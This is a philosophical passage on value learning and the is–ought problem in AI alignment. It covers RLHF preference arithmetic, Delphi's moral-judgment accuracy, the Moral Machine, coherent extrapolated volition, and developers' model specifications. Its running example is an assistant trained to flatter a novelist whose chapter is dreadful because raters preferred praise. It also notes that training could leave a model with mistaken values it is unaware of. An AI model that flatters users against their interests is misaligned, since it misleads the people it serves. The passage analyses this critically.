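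The values a model learns also depend on its training text. Heylighen says that a language model's answers typically have to be "normatively good", which he explains as conforming to values. These are the values of the people who wrote the training texts and of the users the model has to satisfy. An answer can be good in this sense and still be wrong, just as a model can score well on a survey of how closely it matches a country's values and still be wrong.

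## Value learning and the choice of what an AI system should follow

A language model picks up values from its training text whether or not anyone wants it to. Developers who want more control over the result use value learning, in which they collect data about people, estimate what those people value, and make that estimate the AI system's target. Better data and statistics can improve the estimate, but they can't show that it is the right target. Developers also make evaluative choices before they set the target, and some of these look like technical details.

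### A hundred raters and two answers

Developers of chat assistants often use a form of value learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a "reward model" to give higher scores to the kinds of answer that raters prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant what it thinks of the first chapter of his novel, and the chapter is dreadful. Answer A warmly praises the chapter, while Answer B kindly explains why no publisher would take it. The assistant's developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 70 prefer A.

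Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. This is the softmax rule from the example of Ines's cigarettes, with β fixed at 1. If the probability is 0.7, then

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

A gap of 0.85 exactly reproduces the 70% vote, but it doesn't settle whether it is better to flatter a bad novelist or tell him the truth. The 30 raters who preferred B may be right. Using 10,000 raters would shrink the margin of error on the 70% from about nine percentage points to about one, but it would bring the developer no closer to an answer.

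The gap also depends on whose votes she counts and when she asks for them. Suppose 75 of the raters write as a hobby and 25 are professional editors, and 63 of the hobbyists but only 7 of the editors prefer A. Suppose also that a week later, 25 of the people who preferred the praise have changed their minds and nobody has changed the other way.

| Votes the developer uses | Share preferring A | Score gap |
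|---|---|---|
| All 100 raters | 70% | 0.85 |
| Hobbyists and editors, with equal weight for each group | 56% | 0.24 |
| Editors only | 28% | −0.94 |
| All 100 raters, a week later | 45% | −0.20 |

Each row accurately records some set of votes, but two rows favour the praise and two favour the criticism. If the developer only wants to predict what her users will like, which row serves her best is a factual question. But if she wants the assistant to give good advice about novels, she needs a view about whose judgment of advice is good.

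She might treat the original votes as mistakes because the raters later regretted them. That is a claim about what the raters really value, and she could have good evidence for it. But if she throws out the original votes because she disapproves of flattery, she is using her own values to correct the raters' values. She may be right to do so, but then she shouldn't describe the result as what the raters prefer.

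Combining the votes into one score loses information too. The gap would also be 0.85 if all 100 raters were torn and each chose A 70% of the time. The score also doesn't measure how much people care. If each of the 70 cares one unit about getting A, and each of the 30 cares three units about getting B, B has the higher total, 90 units to 70. The developer has to decide whether strength of feeling should count, and it is hard to say when one person's unit equals another's.

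The last choice is how the assistant should use the score, and the raters' votes don't determine this. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer will praise every bad novelist, even though 30% of the raters preferred criticism. It could instead give each answer as often as raters prefer it, or ask the man which kind of feedback he wants.

Other methods of learning from people require similar choices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers systems that learn from a moral expert or from records of many people's behaviour. Somebody has to decide who counts as an expert, and whether the records should include plainly unethical people. He concludes that developers can't solve the problem by inference from human data alone, because the people who supplied the data could be mistaken about what they ought to do.

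### Two meanings of "values"

People who talk about aligning AI with human values can easily overlook these choices, because "values" has the same two meanings here as in the Wingraves' talk about family values. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) distinguishes what people see as desirable, which researchers can learn by observing them, from ethical principles, which observation alone can't establish.

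Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users how to hold a conversation. Some users tweeted racist and misogynistic remarks at it, Tay responded in kind, and Microsoft immediately ended the experiment. They think this shows the practical harm of deriving an "ought" from an "is". But probably no one at Microsoft reasoned that racist remarks must be acceptable because people make them. More likely, the designers didn't foresee what people would say, in which case Tay copied bad behaviour without their having accepted a bad argument.

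Another system they discuss, a robotic wheelchair, learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people. It learned good behavior because the pedestrians it watched behaved well. Designers who choose well-behaved people for a system to learn from are already relying on a view about how people should behave.

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. Researchers used over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries to infer how much people in each region care about saving, for example, a young person rather than an old one. Summarizing people's preferences this way involves no fallacy. But designers of self-driving cars will presumably want to know how the cars ought to behave, and a region's preferences may be prejudiced.

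A designer could reply that the website didn't ask about race. Kim and colleagues answer that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice. They say it made the results both bad anthropology and ethically unsound, since nobody had examined the other preferences either. The charge of bad anthropology seems too strong, because a survey that doesn't ask about race can still be accurate about age. But a designer who then gives people of every race equal weight is rightly using a moral principle that she didn't get from the survey, and she could say so openly.

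Some of this work also uses "utility" in two senses. Utilitarians mean something good in itself, such as happiness, while researchers who infer utilities from choices mean numbers that represent what somebody prefers. If a man would rather save a stranger of his own race than one of another race, those numbers will reflect his prejudice, and a self-driving car that maximised them wouldn't necessarily produce more happiness.

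Learning only from professional ethicists, as one project did, doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues object that we can't check whether the ethicists' intuitions tend to match valid principles unless we have an independent way of knowing which principles are valid. They also cite research suggesting that ethicists' intuitions don't differ much from other people's.

A designer could validly infer what a machine should follow from data about what people value by adding the premise "Machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values." Kim and colleagues reject this premise, much as they did in their 2018 paper, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery and thought it acceptable. Trainers can keep such behaviour out of the data, but then the machine's norms depend on the trainers' own principles, which they should state and defend.

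They prefer to begin with ethical principles, including one about respecting people's autonomy, and to use observation to find out how the principles apply. This approach still needs a lot of data about what people value, because a machine can't respect a patient's decision about her treatment without finding out what she has decided.

### Arguing for a target

These objections defeat the premise that machines should reflect whatever people prefer, but a narrower premise might survive them. Someone who defends a narrower premise with reasons is making a normative argument, which isn't a fallacy, though others can dispute it.

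Gabriel defends a premise of this kind. He distinguishes several things that a machine could follow. A machine that worked for Ines, for example, could follow:

- her instructions, taken literally
- what she meant by them
- the preferences that her behaviour reveals
- the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational
- what is good for her
- moral values, as she or her society understands them

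He thinks the preferences people reveal are a poor guide for three reasons. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others live, some of them intrusive or malicious. And people who have had hard lives may want little because they have learned to expect little, so a machine that gave them what they wanted would preserve the injustice. Following what is good for someone isn't enough either, because stealing might be good for her and still be wrong.

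Gabriel favours moral principles, but he denies that the task is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even if someone found the true theory, they couldn't expect to persuade everybody by evidence and argument, so they would have to impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Imposing it through a powerful technology could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

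One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. Some people accept them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think such rights have reduced suffering. But agreement can be shallow. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on principles such as fairness and transparency, but substantial disagreement about what they mean and how to apply them.

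Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment about what people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist that AI be safe. They might also insist that it benefit the worst off, since any of them could turn out to be in that group.

The third way is to combine people's actual views by voting or some other rule. He warns of a proof that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates some condition that looks mild and reasonable.

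All three start from the conviction that people are free and equal, a moral premise that data about people's preferences can't establish. Gabriel also wants room to constrain AI where a society's practices are oppressive, even if they are popular there. A critic could rightly say that he is relying on his own view of what is oppressive, but choosing what an AI system should follow requires a moral argument.

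The result of a procedure can also be worth following when it is mistaken. A voter may think that the wrong party won an election and still think that party ought to govern, because the election was fair. Similarly, someone could accept that an AI system should follow principles chosen by a fair process while believing that some of them are wrong. So an argument that a system ought to follow certain values may not show that those values are correct.

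Gabriel also says that in practice, an AI system has to follow beliefs about value, not value itself. This is true in one sense, since nobody can act on a moral truth without having some belief about it. But a doctor also has to act on her beliefs about health, and her aim is still to make patients healthy. If a trial shows that a drug is useless, that aim gives her a reason to stop prescribing it. Likewise, a system that aimed at what is right would treat people's moral beliefs as evidence that could be wrong. If it aimed to match those beliefs instead, it would have no reason to check whether they were true.

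### A machine that predicts moral judgments

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. They assembled 1.7 million judgments, mainly from crowdworkers, and used them to train a model that could already answer common-sense questions. Delphi's answers often change with context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

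Their paper states that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time" on new examples. That figure matches the average of its scores on two kinds of question, 91.2% and 94.3%. To get those scores, the researchers asked three crowdworkers whether each answer was plausible and took the majority view. They compare the 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3, an older general-purpose language model. But GPT-3's figure matches the average of two automatic classification scores, so the two percentages measure different things. When the researchers showed GPT-3 thirty examples first and had crowdworkers rate its answers, it scored 82.8%. Delphi's own score fell to 80.4% when it had to classify actions as good, bad or up to the individual.

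In all these tests, "correct" means only that the answer agrees with what crowdworkers think.

Critics made this point soon after the release. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even a very accurate model of this kind could only mimic the population that supplied its data. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, add that most annotators were white and American in the source datasets that report demographics. They also note that some of the judgments aren't clearly moral. For example, Delphi's judgment that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy sounds like medical advice.

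Talat and colleagues' main objection is that Delphi is normative, although its developers call it descriptive. A moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so they argue that any model that produces moral judgments is normative, whatever its developers intended. They also think such a model treats the average opinion as the right one. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on those views could reproduce them.

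In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from around the world since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that treating the most common opinions as binding on everybody requires "additional arguments", and they don't offer any. They also reject using Delphi to guide people's decisions.

This correctly describes what Delphi's accuracy can support, but the comparison with a survey isn't perfect. The World Values Survey might report that 70% of people in a country disapprove of something. Delphi answers "It's wrong", and a user who doesn't know how it works will naturally take that as a verdict. The developers could have used the same data to have Delphi answer "Most of our annotators would call this wrong", which would have made the comparison more apt.

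When people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues say that morality is different because it has no single verifiable answer. They may also be overstating their case here, since some moral realists would disagree. Jiang and colleagues take no side on whether objective moral truths exist, but they point out that a realist could hope for moral judgments to average out near the truth, as guesses about the number of marbles in a jar do.

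Even a moral realist should hesitate to trust a majority of raters. Suppose a moral question has a right answer and 101 raters judge it independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The vote will usually split about 60 to 40 in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart from the votes alone. Averaging guesses of an ox's weight works because some people guess too high and others too low, and because someone can eventually weigh the ox to check the result.

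In one experiment, Delphi's developers tested it against a moral standard of their own. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right, and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2%. The original wording may have led Delphi to describe the world as it is, where many poor people can't exercise their rights.

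This test measures something different from the 92.8% figure. If the crowdworkers believed that homeless people had fewer rights, Delphi could predict their opinion accurately and fail the human-rights test with the same answer. The developers acknowledge that they applied a prescriptive standard in this test. They then trained a new version on further judgments, many about gender, race and other social identities, and disagreement on the original wording fell to about 0.7%. Crowdworkers also supplied those judgments, but the researchers chose the topics to make the model less biased.

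In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the system more carefully. They now say that Delphi predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States, and they present the same 92.8% as how often its predictions match crowdworkers' labels. They add that most of the crowdworkers were educated and white, and that releasing their judgments doesn't necessarily mean endorsing them. But they keep some of the old wording, such as that general-purpose models have a limited "moral sense" and need "moral textbooks", which they base on results like GPT-4's score of 79.5% without examples. Strictly, the scores show that those models were worse than Delphi at predicting these crowdworkers' labels.

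The paper also describes a hybrid system that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from a philosophical theory of common morality, such as a rule against killing. The original Delphi had said that genocide was okay "if it creates jobs", and the developers wanted a system that could use reasoning to correct such answers. Jiang and colleagues cite Rawls's view that ethics has to use principles and people's judgments to correct each other. They accept that Delphi by itself supplies only the judgments. Whoever adds the principles has to defend them and decide which should give way when a principle and a common judgment conflict.

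### What a choice leaves unclear

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of human values will keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. One of his reasons is the is–ought gap. He imagines a rater who chooses option A over option B. Her choice might express a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or a wish to conform. She might also have misunderstood the options, or be trying to influence the system's future answers. The recorded choice would be the same, and Spizzirri says that no further data about behaviour could remove the ambiguity, because what she chose does not establish what ought to be chosen.

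But all of his possibilities are about the rater. Whether she acted from commitment or on a whim is a fact about her mind that is hard to discover from her choices, and the same difficulty arose when Ines bought cigarettes. An investigator could make progress by interviewing her, or by offering her the same choice when nobody was watching, though he would have to assume something about how her choices reflect her values.

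Suppose he establishes that she chose A from a deep ethical commitment. He now knows what she values, but not whether her commitment is a good one. Some people, for example, have been deeply committed to racial segregation. The is–ought gap arises at this point, after he has resolved the ambiguity in Spizzirri's example.

Developers who don't know why raters chose as they did can improve their questions or study the raters more closely. But if they know exactly what the raters value and doubt that it is right, they need moral arguments. A developer who confuses these problems might spend years refining a questionnaire to learn whether the raters' values are right, which no questionnaire can establish, or might give up on finding out what people want because data can't establish what they ought to want.

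Spizzirri argues similarly when he objects to methods that assume people have a utility function, calling the assumption a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. But whether a person's preferences fit a single ranking is a fact about that person, just as the foundation's lack of a single ranking is a fact about the foundation. The assumption becomes normative when developers use it to settle conflicts that people haven't settled themselves, for example by deciding how much freedom of expression a given gain in safety is worth.

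His broader conclusion doesn't depend on the example. He is right that preference data record what people prefer, not what they ought to prefer. He also argues convincingly that moral realism wouldn't solve the problem. Even if there are objective moral truths, developers still have to find out what they are, and need a way to tell whether their system has learned those truths or only its raters' biases.

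Updating the data doesn't help with this either because, as Spizzirri says, data about behaviour don't justify a moral conclusion just by being more recent. He hopes instead for systems whose values keep developing through their dealings with people, though he admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable. The same objection applies to his proposal, because how a system's values develop is another fact about the system, and those values could get worse. He would need to explain what makes some changes improvements.

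### Following what people would want

Many people would rather have machines follow what humanity would want after learning and reflection than what it wants now. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described in 2004. Roughly, a powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. It would then act on the wishes they would share.

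This target avoids some obvious mistakes. If engineers in ancient Athens had built a machine to enforce their moral opinions forever, it would have enforced slavery. A machine that tried to work out what the Athenians would think with more knowledge and reflection might not have.

But even if there is a definite answer to what people would want under those conditions, it is still a fact about people. A week after they voted, 55 of the 100 raters preferred honest criticism to praise. If the developer had predicted this on the first day, she would have known what most of her raters would come to want, but not that criticism was better. The same would be true if the raters were all of humanity and reflected for a thousand years. Gabriel makes the related point that someone has to apply a "corrective lens" to people's actual preferences to find their informed ones. If Hume was right, a person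 could be fully informed, reason perfectly about means and ends, and still want to hurt people.

For example, suppose that an ideally informed humanity would agree that animal suffering doesn't matter. Someone who thinks this suffering is bad in itself would have to say that humanity had converged on a mistake. She could also object to extrapolating only human wishes, since animals have a stake in the result. Someone who thinks that idealised values determine what is valuable might say there was no mistake, at least for human beings. These two people would be disagreeing about ethics, and a perfect prediction of humanity's conclusions wouldn't settle their disagreement.

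Yudkowsky argued for following extrapolated volition. He didn't want a few programmers to decide humanity's future by their own moral opinions, or people to have a reason to fight over whose opinions went into the machine. He also wanted to leave room for moral progress. These are good reasons, and they might persuade people who disagree about whether any values are objectively correct. They serve as bridge premises, connecting the fact about what people would want to the conclusion that the machine should act on it.

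Bostrom discusses a different target in *Superintelligence*, a machine that works out what is morally right and does it. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were mistaken, this machine would ignore them. But the design works only if there is a right answer that the machine can find, and people might hate that answer. Even someone who is sure that moral realism is true would have to choose between the two designs by weighing the risk that humanity would agree on something wrong against the risk that a machine would do something terrible in the name of morality.

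### How developers word their aims

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, states the hope that Claude will be good, wise and virtuous. This appears to be a different aim from matching what raters or the public prefer. The constitution uses ethical words in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics turns out to give them. It leaves open whether ethics is objective, whether it depends on culture or on people's attitudes, and whether ordinary moral talk is confused.

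The constitution also asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical aims for now. One reason it gives is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with mistaken values without knowing it. Anthropic would therefore need to know both what Claude values and whether those values are good before it could safely relax this priority.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus more on whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. They generally instruct the model to present the main perspectives fairly on moral questions that divide people, without taking a side, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. They offer no theory of what makes these violations wrong, so a realist and an expressivist could both endorse the instruction.

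A company doesn't need to settle metaethics before it writes such a document, as a hospital doesn't need a theory of value before it tells its staff to be kind. But a developer who words an aim in ethical terms still faces the choices that come with using data. To train a model to be good, the developer needs people or other models to judge which answers are good, and the training rewards agreement with those judgments. Spizzirri makes this criticism of an earlier Anthropic method, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. He says that the model learns which revisions count as complying with the principles, and may not grasp what the principles mean. He has no proof that a model can't learn to understand a principle from examples, as children seem to. But if the judges mistake flattery for kindness, a model can be rated as kind for praising bad novels.
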